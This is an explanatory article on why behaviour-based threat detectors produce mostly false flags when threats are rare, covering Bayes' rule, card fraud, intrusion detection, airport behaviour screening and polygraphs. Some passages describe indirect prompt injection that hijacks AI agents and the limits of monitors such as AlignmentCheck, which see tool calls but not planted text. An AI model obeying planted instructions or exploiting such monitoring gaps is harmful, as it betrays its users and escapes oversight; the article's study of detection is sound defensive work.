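# Inferring intent from behaviour: base rates and the accuracy of threat detection

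## What a behaviour-based detector does and the terms used to judge it

Behaviour-based threat detection records what people, accounts or machines do and picks out the few that may be dangerous. The people who run such a system usually want to know what somebody intends, but they have only a log of what was done. A detector, nowadays almost always software, uses the log to score each case and flags those with high scores. Most problems in this field arise when people infer more from a high score than it can support.

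Many fields use detectors of this kind. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of the techniques, lists uses in detecting fraud involving credit cards, mobile phones, insurance and health care. It also covers insider trading, computer break-ins, faults in safety-critical machines, disease outbreaks and military surveillance of enemy activity. Airports, welfare agencies, intelligence services and employers worried about disloyal staff use such detectors too. The newest users include AI companies, which screen their customers' accounts for misuse, and organisations that run AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools such as mail clients and payment services.

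### From a record to an action

Chandola and colleagues describe a shopper who usually spends about $100 a week but spends $1,000 in Christmas week. One week in July, $1,000 is charged to the shopper's card.

The bank first records the payment. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) lists what a card database typically holds, including the merchant's code, the account number, the types of card and purchase, the client's name, the amount and the date. Software then turns the record into features, which are quantities it can compare across cases, such as the amount divided by what this customer usually spends at this time of year. The choice of features affects which purchases look unusual. If the amount is the only feature, the July purchase looks the same as the one in December, but adding the season makes the July purchase stand out.

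A formula combines the features into one number, which Bolton and Hand call a suspicion score. The bank flags any case that scores at or above a fixed threshold. A flag means only that the detector has marked the case as suspicious. An analyst reviews the flagged payment, perhaps by phoning the customer, and the bank then blocks the card or lets the matter drop. Reviewing every record in detail would be too expensive, so investigators use the scores to focus on the cases that score highest or whose scores have suddenly jumped.

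NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), the US standards agency's handbook on spotting computer break-ins, distinguishes detection systems, which alert an administrator, from prevention systems, which can also end a session or block an account on their own. If a prevention system flags an innocent user by mistake, it can cut off that user before anyone has reviewed the case.

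A detector for AI agents works the same way. An agent reads emails and web pages as it works, and an attacker can plant instructions in them that redirect the agent, a technique called indirect prompt injection. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that look for such hijacks in the trace, the record of which tools the agent called and what they returned. One detector uses ten features that leave out the tools' names. They include the length of the session, the variety of tools, the share of calls that write or change something, and the length of the text the tools returned. Logistic regression, a standard method that weights the features and adds them up, produces the score. The main threshold was the score that 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data reached or exceeded. Flagged sessions go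 to an analyst. The detector scores a session only after it has ended, so the money or data may already be gone when a hijack is caught.

### Three ways to compute a score

The simplest detectors compare each event with a list of known bad patterns, or signatures. NIST's example is an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe, both characteristic of a known piece of malware. Someone must have already seen a threat and recorded its signature, and Axelsson (2000) points out that the signature database needs frequent updating. Signature matching therefore misses new threats, and it often misses slightly altered versions of old ones. If the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe, the signature no longer matches. Simple matching also checks each event separately, so it can miss an attack that unfolds over several events when no single event reveals it.

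Supervised learning replaces the list with examples. Analysts label past cases as threats or harmless, and an algorithm fits a formula that separates the two groups. The formula can catch variants that nobody has written down, provided they resemble the examples. The method's weak point is its labels, which can be wrong or hard to obtain. Bolton and Hand note that an unnoticed fraud is labelled as a legitimate payment, while a customer may misreport a legitimate payment as fraud. Chandola and colleagues add that experts often have to label cases by hand, and that examples of every type of threat are much harder to get than examples of normal behaviour. When real cases are scarce, researchers sometimes create synthetic ones. AgentDrift, one of the two collections that Abbasi and colleagues used, consists of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions generated with a language model.

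Even with perfect labels, supervised learning finds only the kinds of threat that have already occurred. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) describes this problem in computer security, where adversaries keep changing their methods and old examples no longer resemble new attacks.

Anomaly detection needs no examples of threats. The software builds a profile of normal behaviour and scores each case by how far it departs from that profile. In NIST's example, web traffic normally takes up 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, and the system alerts an administrator when the share rises well above that. Some versions need a set of cases labelled as normal. Others need no labels, but Chandola and colleagues warn that these give many false alarms unless normal cases greatly outnumber anomalies.

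A profile of normal behaviour can expose an attack nobody has seen before. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a survey, still gives this as the main advantage over signatures, and names false positives as a drawback when harmless behaviour changes over time. NIST gives the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job does not run while the software is learning the profile, its next run sets off an alert. The software can also miss an intruder who was already active during the learning period, because that activity becomes part of the "normal" profile. Where the profile updates itself, an attacker can avoid detection by increasing malicious activity slowly enough for the profile to absorb it.

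An anomaly can also be a sequence of events that are each normal on their own. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a computer log in which a buffer overflow (a program writing past the memory set aside for it) is followed by a remote login and then a file transfer. Each of these events also occurs elsewhere in the log without being an anomaly, but in this order they fit a typical attack from outside followed by the copying of data off the machine. A detector that scores each event separately would miss the sequence.

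Most working systems mix these methods, but one recent design fits none of them neatly. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, uses a language model to read the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and judge whether the latest action serves some goal other than the user's. It doesn't need labelled sessions or a profile of normal activity from the place where it will run. Any ability it has comes from the language model's general training and a few worked examples in its instructions, so it is hard to predict what it will miss.

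### Counting hits and errors

Suppose a company audits 1,000 agent sessions and somebody knows the truth about each one. The counts below are invented to help define the terms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless cases | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all monitored cases that are real threats, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real threats that the detector flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats, 16 of 65, or about 25%.

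People easily confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are false. In the table, the false-positive rate is 5%, but about 75% of flags are false. Both figures count the same 49 mistakes, the first as a share of all non-threats and the second as a share of all flags. The gap between them widens as real threats become rarer.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is a poor guide here. The detector in the table is right in 947 of 1,000 cases, but one that never flagged anything would be right in 980. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, note that at a 1% base rate a model can reach 99% accuracy without finding any true cases.

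All the counts in the "Flagged" column depend on the threshold. Raising it removes some of the 49 false flags and probably some of the 16 true ones, while lowering it increases both. NIST treats this trade-off as unavoidable in most cases, and reports that many organisations choose to miss fewer attacks even though their analysts must then spend more time checking false flags. A true-positive rate means very little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a detector can reach 100% by flagging everything.

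To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. *An Intuitive Explanation of ROC and AUC* (2021), a tutorial for students, explains that the area under it is the chance that the detector scores a random threat above a random harmless case. The 20 threats and 980 harmless sessions in the table make 19,600 such pairs. An AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the threat has the higher score in 17,640 of them, counting each tie as half. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

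The AUROC does not depend on the base rate. If the company audited ten times as many harmless sessions with the same spread of scores, the false flags would rise from 49 to 490 and the AUROC would stay the same. It therefore helps in judging whether a detector can rank cases at all, but is nearly useless for predicting how many false flags an analyst will have to review.

All of these figures depend on ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of whether a case really was a threat. The invented table assumes this knowledge, but in practice somebody has to establish it case by case, and even a laboratory may have to use a proxy. AgentDojo, the other collection that Abbasi and colleagues used, counts a session as compromised when a built-in check finds that the attacker reached the goal. For attacks meant only to stop the agent from finishing its work, the check counts every session in which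 the user's task was left undone, presumably including those where the agent failed for unrelated reasons. Such attacks account for 101 of the 2,294 compromised sessions, so the effect is small, but Abbasi and colleagues list it among the things that could distort their results.

The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases are in the test. A hard negative is a harmless case that closely resembles a threat, such as a session in which the user really did ask the agent to send a folder of invoices to an outside address. This is a fairer test than a session that only checks a calendar, which most detectors will not flag. AgentDrift separates its 4,000 ordinary harmless sessions from its 1,500 hard negatives. It also includes 1,500 failed attacks, in which somebody planted instructions that the agent did not follow. Whether those are threats depends on whether the company wants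 to find attackers or hijacked agents. Abbasi and colleagues treated them as harmless in training and scored them separately in the test.

### What people read into a flag

When the bank's software flags the July purchase, a person may take the flag to mean that the purchase is unusual, that it belongs to a dangerous type (here, use of a stolen card), or that somebody intends harm. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

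To show that behaviour is unusual, the bank needs to know what is normal, and for whom. *PersonaAgent* (2026), which describes a system for scoring card transactions, gives two cases in which comparison with other people's payments produced the wrong result. The first was a money transfer of between $100 and $200, well below the usual amount for that kind of merchant. An initial score missed it, although it was a true anomaly and its score against the card's own spending was at the 99th percentile. The second was a payment of more than $500, far above the usual amount for its kind of merchant. It set off a false alert, although its score against the card's own spending was only at the 7th percentile.

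Judging whether unusual behaviour is dangerous requires knowledge of outcomes. The shopper may have bought a refrigerator. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* quotes a classic definition in which an outlier arouses suspicion that "it was generated by a different mechanism", and replacing a broken refrigerator is a different mechanism from buying the weekly groceries. The bank needs to know how much more common such purchases are among thefts than among honest payments, and distance from normal does not provide that. The *Meta-Analysis* acknowledges this gap, since its detectors look for statistical outliers in the "hope that those outliers are anomalies", meaning the cases that the analyst wants to find.

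Establishing intent requires another kind of evidence, about what a particular person knew and wanted. Behaviour can be exactly the type a detector is built to find and still involve no malice. NIST gives the example of someone who mistypes a computer's address and so tries to connect to a system without authorisation. Ekin et al. (2018) say that medical overpayments can be fraud, waste or abuse. Statistical methods pick out suspicious activity, and auditors then investigate both intentional and unintentional wrongdoing.

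The person who intends harm may also be someone other than the account holder. If a thief uses a stolen card, the flag is attached to the account of the customer being robbed. A hijacked AI agent sends out a user's data without the user asking for it, on the instructions of an attacker who may not appear in the user's account at all.

Different scoring methods support different claims. Distance from normal can show only that a case is unusual. A signature or a set of labelled examples can show that a case resembles earlier threats, whether or not it is unusual. Neither method can show intent. AlignmentCheck addresses goals, but its evidence in the tests was limited to the user's request and the names and arguments of the agent's tool calls. It did not include the text in which an attacker would have planted the instructions. A single score can also combine claims. Bolton and Hand say that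 a higher suspicion score means a case is either more unusual or more like earlier fraud, so an analyst who sees only the number cannot tell which.

They write that statistical analysis alone can seldom make anyone certain that a fraud has taken place, and that a high score should prompt a closer investigation. The July purchase was unusual, which is reason enough to phone the cardholder. Blocking the card requires some evidence that purchases like this one tend to be thefts, and accusing the cardholder requires evidence about the cardholder, which the spending record alone will rarely contain.

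## Why most flags are false when the threat is rare

In the invented audit of 1,000 agent sessions, one session in 50 was a real threat and about a quarter of the flags were true. Terrorists and computer intruders make up a far smaller share of monitored people and events. As the base rate falls, so does precision, even if the detector works just as well.

### From error rates to precision

Write b for the base rate, t for the true-positive rate and f for the false-positive rate. Of N monitored cases, N × b are real threats, and the detector flags N × b × t of them. The other N × (1 − b) cases are harmless, and it flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. N cancels out of the precision, which leaves:

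precision = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, applied to a flag. It is easier to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4). Dividing the true flags by the false ones gives:

odds after a flag = b / (1 − b) × t / f

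The first fraction is the prior odds, or the odds before anyone looked at the detector's output. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common flags are among threats than among harmless cases.

Suppose an agency screens a million people, 10 of whom are dangerous, with a detector that flags 90% of the dangerous people and 1% of the harmless ones. The detector flags 9 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are dangerous, is about 0.09%. The odds that a person is dangerous are 1 to 99,999 before screening, and a flag multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of 90 (90% divided by 1%), which raises them to about 1 to 1,100.

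The flag carries information, since a flagged person is about 90 times as likely to be dangerous as a person picked at random. But an agency that treated every flagged person as dangerous would be wrong about more than 99.9% of them.

Most people greatly overestimate the chance that a positive result is correct, because they focus on the quality of the test and forget how rare the condition is. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the usual medical example, a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it.

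### How strong the evidence has to be

The odds form can also be used to calculate the likelihood ratio a detector needs to reach a given precision. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) did this for the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. The last row below applies the same formula to the agency's million people.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio for 25% precision | For 50% | For 90% |
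|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 171 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 441 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 891 |
| 0.001% | 33,333 | 99,999 | 899,991 |

In most US jurisdictions, police re-arrest 2–5% of released defendants for a violent felony, and Pollanen estimates that the risk assessment tools courts use have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. In data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS, a widely used tool, flagged 39.6% of the people whom police later arrested for violence and 9.2% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Of the people it flagged, 47% were later arrested for violence, but only because a broad definition of violence put the base rate at 17.3%. With the same likelihood ratio and a base rate of 3%, that share would be 12%.

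Rescaling the scores cannot close this gap, because if the defendants stay in the same order, a threshold adjusted to match flags the same people as before.

The likelihood ratio also depends on who the harmless people are. Pollanen gives an invented example in which police watch one group more closely than another, so its harmless members have more recorded "risk factors". Both groups offend at the same 3% rate, and the tool flags 62.4% of offenders in each. But it flags 1.1% of the harmless people in the less-policed group and 14.8% in the other. As a result, 64% of the people flagged in the less-policed group are offenders, compared with 11% in the other.

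### Axelsson's computer site

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to a small computer site with a few dozen machines and a couple of dozen users, which might log 1,000,000 records of activity a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million belonged to an intrusion. Axelsson took the figure of ten from an earlier study of system logs, but guessed the number of intrusions because real figures were hard to get.

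Axelsson then grouped the records in tens, giving 100,000 events a day, including two intrusions. Axelsson reports the precision figures in the first row below and the 2% in the third, and the others follow from the same formula.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the detector catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
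| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

Catching more intrusions does little to make flags more reliable. Raising the true-positive rate from 70% to 100%, its maximum, makes the likelihood ratio only about 1.4 times as high. Lowering the false-positive rate can help much more, because it can keep falling and each tenfold cut multiplies the ratio by ten.

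Axelsson concluded that the site needed a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. Its one security officer probably had other duties and would soon learn to ignore the alarms if half of them were false. The assumption about ignoring alarms came from studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills, since nobody had tested this in computer security.

In an earlier version of the analysis, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach that rate and still catch at least half of the intrusions. He was a little more hopeful in the 2000 version, which compared the target with published test results. The best signature-based system came close, while the anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Several systems missed the target by a factor of between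 10 and 1,000, which would make between one alarm in ten and one in 1,000 true. Even the good results need some caution, because a rate this low is hard to measure. A test on 10,000 harmless events would probably produce no false alarms.

A base rate also depends on the unit being counted. Two intrusions a day are only 2 in 100,000 events, but nearly every day would count as positive if the officer only wanted to know whether anybody had attacked the site that day.

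### Adding more tests

The agency could test its 10,009 flagged people again. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 90% of the dangerous people in this group and 1% of the harmless ones. A third such test would flag the same percentages of the people flagged by the second.

| After test | Dangerous people still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Precision | Dangerous people missed |
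|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 1 | 88% | 2.7 |

*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer defences, gives the general rule that when a case must fail two tests to be flagged, their true-positive rates multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. Their likelihood ratios therefore multiply too. Three tests that each have a likelihood ratio of 90 have a combined ratio of 729,000, which turns prior odds of 1 to 99,999 into odds of about 7 to 1.

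This also raises the share of threats the agency misses from one in ten to more than one in four. A single detector that counts suspicious signs has the same problem. In the model in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), requiring more matching signs reduces false flags very quickly and at first loses few true ones. Once the detector requires more signs than a real target typically shows, it loses many of the true flags as well.

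The table's figures also depend on the tests making unrelated mistakes, but whatever made a harmless person look suspicious on the first test is usually still there on the second. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 wrongly flagged people have a job that takes them to war zones, and that this sets off every test. The second test flags those 500 people again, along with 1% of the other 9,500, which leaves 595 harmless people and a precision of 1.3%. The third test clears 94 of them and misses about one dangerous person. That leaves 501 harmless people and a precision of 1.4%, compared with 88% if the tests' mistakes were unrelated.

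Language models that check one another's work share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

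In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the two-stage arrangement on tasks such as marking essays and grading chatbot replies. A cheap classifier judged each item, and a language model took over where the classifier was unsure. The language models repeated 96% of the classifier's most confident errors, whereas independent judges would have repeated about 50%. The combination saved money, but it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that share a consistent error don't contradict each other, so agreement between the two stages doesn't rule out a mistake.

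None of these experiments tested threat detection, so the exact figures may not apply to it. *Agentic Security* advises that the second stage use a model from another provider, a different type of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake. Switching provider looks like the weakest of these options, because Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised the agreement on those questions by only about two percentage points.

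Estimates of how many people will be falsely flagged can also be too high when the same people are wrongly flagged repeatedly. In 2003 a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, warned that monthly screening of everyone in the US with an error rate of 0.1% could wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, objected that the committee had treated each month's errors as largely independent. If the system mostly flags the same people every month, the yearly total could be as little as a tenth as large, though those people would be under suspicion all year.

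### When a flag is worth acting on

How much precision a flag needs depends on what somebody will do about it. Let p be the probability that a flagged case is a threat, F the cost of acting against a harmless case, and M the cost of leaving a real threat alone. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

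p > F / (F + M)

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs and benefits. Elkan points out that refusing a large card payment can be rational even when it is probably legitimate. In the paper's example, refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, and approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount. For a $1,000 payment like the one in July, wrongly refusing leaves the bank $40 worse off than approving, and wrongly approving leaves it $1,020 worse off than refusing. The bank should refuse once the probability of fraud passes 40 / 1,060, or about 4%.

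Suppose that the agency's second look at a file costs $100 and a missed threat costs $1 million. A second look is then worthwhile if the chance that the person is a threat is above about 0.01%. That chance is 0.09% for a flagged person and 0.001% for a person picked at random, so the agency should look again at all 10,009 people on its list, although nearly all of them are harmless.

The threshold is very different for an irreversible act, such as killing a suspect. If killing a harmless person is as bad as missing a dangerous one, the threshold is a 50% probability that the suspect is dangerous. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, which even three independent tests do not reach. The threshold depends heavily on F, the harm of acting against a harmless person, and the people who estimate F are rarely the ones who would suffer that harm.

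Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to measure F for jail by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time locked up. The answers implied that even a short stay does grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify defendants who warrant detention. Pollanen calculates that at a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, a court would detain nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence.

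Gathering more evidence is often an option between ignoring a case and acting on it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should neither test nor treat below the lower one, treat without further testing above the upper one, and run another test in between. Both thresholds depend partly on the test's risks and reliability.

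This reasoning requires the actual probability that a person is dangerous, and a detector's score often isn't that probability. Engineers often train detectors on data in which threats are far more common than in real life. If half the training cases were threats, a score of 99% means the odds that a person is dangerous are 99 to 1, but only in a population where half the people are dangerous. Where only 1% are dangerous, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the same score means a 50% chance that the person is dangerous. Elkan gives a formula for this conversion.

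### The case for a crude first screen

The cost rule leads to the best reply to the base-rate objection. Senator's *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (2009) argues that critics who multiply a false-positive rate by a whole population are assuming a design no competent engineer would build. Real security systems work in stages. The first stage should miss as few threats as possible, and later stages, which can use more expensive or more sensitive data, remove the false flags.

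Senator's example has 300 million people, 3,000 of them real threats. A single 99.9% accurate detector would flag about 100 harmless people for every threat. Senator instead starts with a high-risk group, 5% of the population, whose members are ten times as likely to be threats, and applies two independent stages that are 99% and 99.9% accurate. If "ten times" is relative to everyone outside the group, the group contains about 1,030 of the 3,000 threats. The two stages would flag nearly all of those and about 150 harmless people, so roughly 87% of the people flagged would be real threats.

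That is a large improvement, but the system never examines the other two-thirds of the threats. Senator claims it would still detect almost all groups of reasonable size, because investigators who find one member can trace the rest. It would miss lone attackers outside the high-risk group.

Jensen and colleagues had simulated a related method, which gives each person a noisy first score and then averages it with the scores of the people they are linked to. In their main example, threats came in groups of five and half of each person's links stayed inside the group. The averaged scores were better at every threshold. They acknowledged that the method gains almost nothing against people who act alone, and that a clever group can avoid contact or create misleading links. They also noted that members of a harmless group may resemble one another in whatever the first test measures, so that the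 whole group scores high. Their example assumed that 2% of groups were dangerous, although they noted that even very high estimates put terrorists below 1 in 10,000 of the US population.

A low-precision first screen is defensible if a good second stage exists and nothing bad happens to people while they wait for it. Senator accepts the second condition, writing that a match to a pattern should not by itself lead to "any consequential action". The second stage must also use evidence that the first did not. After a mammogram, a biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer, but no comparable test shows what a person means to do next year.

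The second stage must also handle the volume. At ten minutes a file, one person could review the agency's 10,009 cases in about a year. At a day each, they would take more than 40 person-years. Reviewers who see almost nothing but false flags may also stop looking carefully. A rarer threat hardly reduces the work, because nearly all of it comes from harmless cases. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) shows this in a factory setting. About 8% of the images showed a defect, but the first stage passed on 53% of all images, and 85% of those were false alarms. If only 1% of the images had shown a defect, the first stage would still have passed on 50%.

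### Waiting for more signals

An organisation can keep watching a flagged person to see whether the detector flags them again, instead of commissioning another test. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2002) used this idea in *Can Total Information Awareness work* to defend a US government data-mining programme, arguing that suspicious patterns stand out from the noise with enough history and repetition.

Suppose one user in 1,000 is an intruder, and intruders set off a signal on half of all days while ordinary users do so on 5% of days. Each signal multiplies the odds that a user is an intruder by ten, so signals on three successive days raise the odds from 1:999 to about even. Each day without a signal roughly halves the odds, but a rule that only counts signals ignores those days. Ordinary users set off three signals every 60 days on average, so a "three strikes" rule with no time limit would eventually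 flag nearly everyone.

Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, worked out how long a company should wait before acting on a signal. The best policy is hard to use in practice because it accounts for costs in all later periods, so they also derived a "myopic" one. A related paper, *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), uses that word for a policy that minimises expected cost in the current period only. In their simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the best one and did better than strike-counting rules.

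Repeated signals are even more prone to shared errors than separate tests are. An administrator who copies large files every night will set off the same signal every night, and ten of those signals provide little more evidence of a threat than one. Waiting for more signals also gives a real intruder more time, so it suits slow threats, such as an employee who takes a few documents a week, but not someone who can copy the whole customer database in ten minutes and be gone before the second signal.

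## From unusual behaviour to hostile intent: airport screening, polygraphs and terrorist data mining

The formulas for precision require a likelihood ratio, which is how often a sign occurs among attackers divided by how often it occurs among everyone else. Nobody has measured these frequencies for most of the signs that airport officers and counterterrorism analysts look for.

Unusual behaviour is not always evidence of hostile intent. Few passengers carry a cello through a checkpoint, but attackers presumably do so about as often as other passengers, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Sweating is more promising. Suppose 60% of attackers sweat visibly at the checkpoint, compared with 10% of other passengers, who may be late, ill, afraid of flying or wearing a heavy coat. The likelihood ratio is then 6, but if one passenger in 100 million is an attacker, a sweating passenger still has only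 about a 1 in 17 million chance of being one.

Sommer and Paxson (2010) described a version of this problem in *Outside the Closed World*, which examined why so few working networks used the anomaly detectors that researchers published. One reason they gave was a "semantic gap" between detecting that traffic differs from the profile and knowing what it means to the person running the network. The traffic might come from an attack, a new piece of software or a user who has started sharing files. Whether file sharing is a violation depends on the site's own rules, which the traffic data do not contain. Sommer and Paxson urged researchers to work out what sets off a detector and why, instead of only reporting its scores.

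The gap is wider with people, because the conclusion concerns a state of mind. An officer who sees a passenger sweat may infer fear, then lying from the fear, and a planned attack from the lying. Each step has possible innocent explanations. In *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists*, the US National Research Council (2008) judged that the scientific support for reading mental states from behaviour and physiology was strongest for simple emotions and arousal, weak for deception and nonexistent for terrorist intent.

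Attackers can also look ordinary. Jonas and Harper note in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that the September 11, 2001 hijackers did little to hide. Two of them, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, got California driving licences in their real names, and al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego phone book.

### Watching passengers for signs of fear

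The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, built a large programme to infer hostile intent from signs of fear, called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). It began testing SPOT in 2003 and started rolling it out in the 2007 fiscal year. By 2012 it had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports. *Aviation Security* (2013), a review by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), put the total cost since 2007 at about $900 million.

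Two officers watched the queue and chatted briefly with passengers. TSA said an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. The officers had learned 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and the like, which they added up using a points system. If a passenger reached a first threshold, the officers searched the passenger and the bags and asked casual questions, which took 13 minutes on average. If the points then passed a second threshold, or if the officers found something like a forged document, they called the police. This has the form of the two-stage design that Senator recommends, but the second stage relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the first.

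GAO found little reason to think that the signs worked. It looked at four reviews that together covered more than 400 studies of lie detection. People judging from behaviour were right 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If they were equally good at spotting lies and truths, their judgements had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. In one of the reviews, people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than anyone else. In experiments covered by another, people moved their hands and feet less when they lied, contrary to popular belief.

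The main evidence in SPOT's favour was a study that the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, published in 2011. It compared 23,265 passengers whom officers selected using SPOT with 71,589 selected at random, at 43 airports. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on how "high-risk" was defined. However, the study had several problems.

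Passengers counted as high-risk if they had a forged document or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if the police arrested them. Most of the arrests that followed SPOT referrals were for other matters, including outstanding warrants, public drunkenness and disorderly conduct. None of the definitions involved terrorism. A traveller with a forged passport has good reason to be nervous around officials, but someone planning an attack may not be nervous in the same way. JASON, a group of scientists advising the Defense Department, had objected in 2008 that such studies equate catching drug smugglers with catching terrorists.

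The comparison with random selection was also unfair. Passengers picked for their behaviour already had enough points to reach the first threshold when the search began, while those picked at random had few or none. The threshold for calling the police was the same for both groups, so officers called the police more often about the first group, and nobody could be arrested without that call. The officers also knew which passengers had been picked at random and may have searched them less carefully.

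The two groups were also screened at different times of year. Officers screened 61% of the random group between July and September 2010, but only 33% of the SPOT group, and summer passengers may differ from winter ones. An earlier study of a similar programme in another country suggests how much such differences between groups can matter. Passengers whom officers chose by behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than those chosen at random, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers of similar physical appearance. The researchers attributed the original result largely to profiling.

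It was also unclear whether officers judged behaviour consistently. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret certain behaviours differently. Over two years, individual officers' referrals ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 of 2,199 officers were not associated with any referral. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO examined. TSA suggested that passengers differ between airports, which may explain part of the variation, but it could not supply the data to check this.

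GAO concluded that the available evidence did not support using behavioural signs to identify threats, and recommended that TSA limit the programme's funding until it had such evidence. The department disagreed. GAO's conclusion did not establish that SPOT had failed, as the flawed 2011 study couldn't show that the signs were useless either. But TSA had deployed the programme nationally before validating it, and by 2017 it still had little supporting evidence. By then it had cut the funding and shortened the list to 36 signs, including how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) checked all 178 sources that TSA cited for the new list, and found that 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 sources provided valid evidence for the signs they were meant to support, and 28 of the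 36 signs had no valid evidence. A later GAO report added that TSA had data on how well passenger prescreening, baggage checks and explosives-detecting dogs worked, but none for behaviour detection.

### The polygraph and ten spies

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. These measurements are better than an officer's observations, but inferring deception from them has the same weakness. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) explains that fear of being judged a liar affects the responses, and truthful people can have that fear too. Anxiety about the test can also affect them. The report cites some evidence that truthful people respond in ways that resemble lying when they belong to stigmatised groups or when others believe they are guilty.

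The Department of Energy used the polygraph to screen staff at its laboratories for spies. To show what such screening could achieve, the Council's committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index (the AUROC) of 0.90. It worked out the results at two thresholds, and the precision figures below are calculated from its counts.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Precision | Spies who pass |
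|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Set to limit false positives | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 8 |

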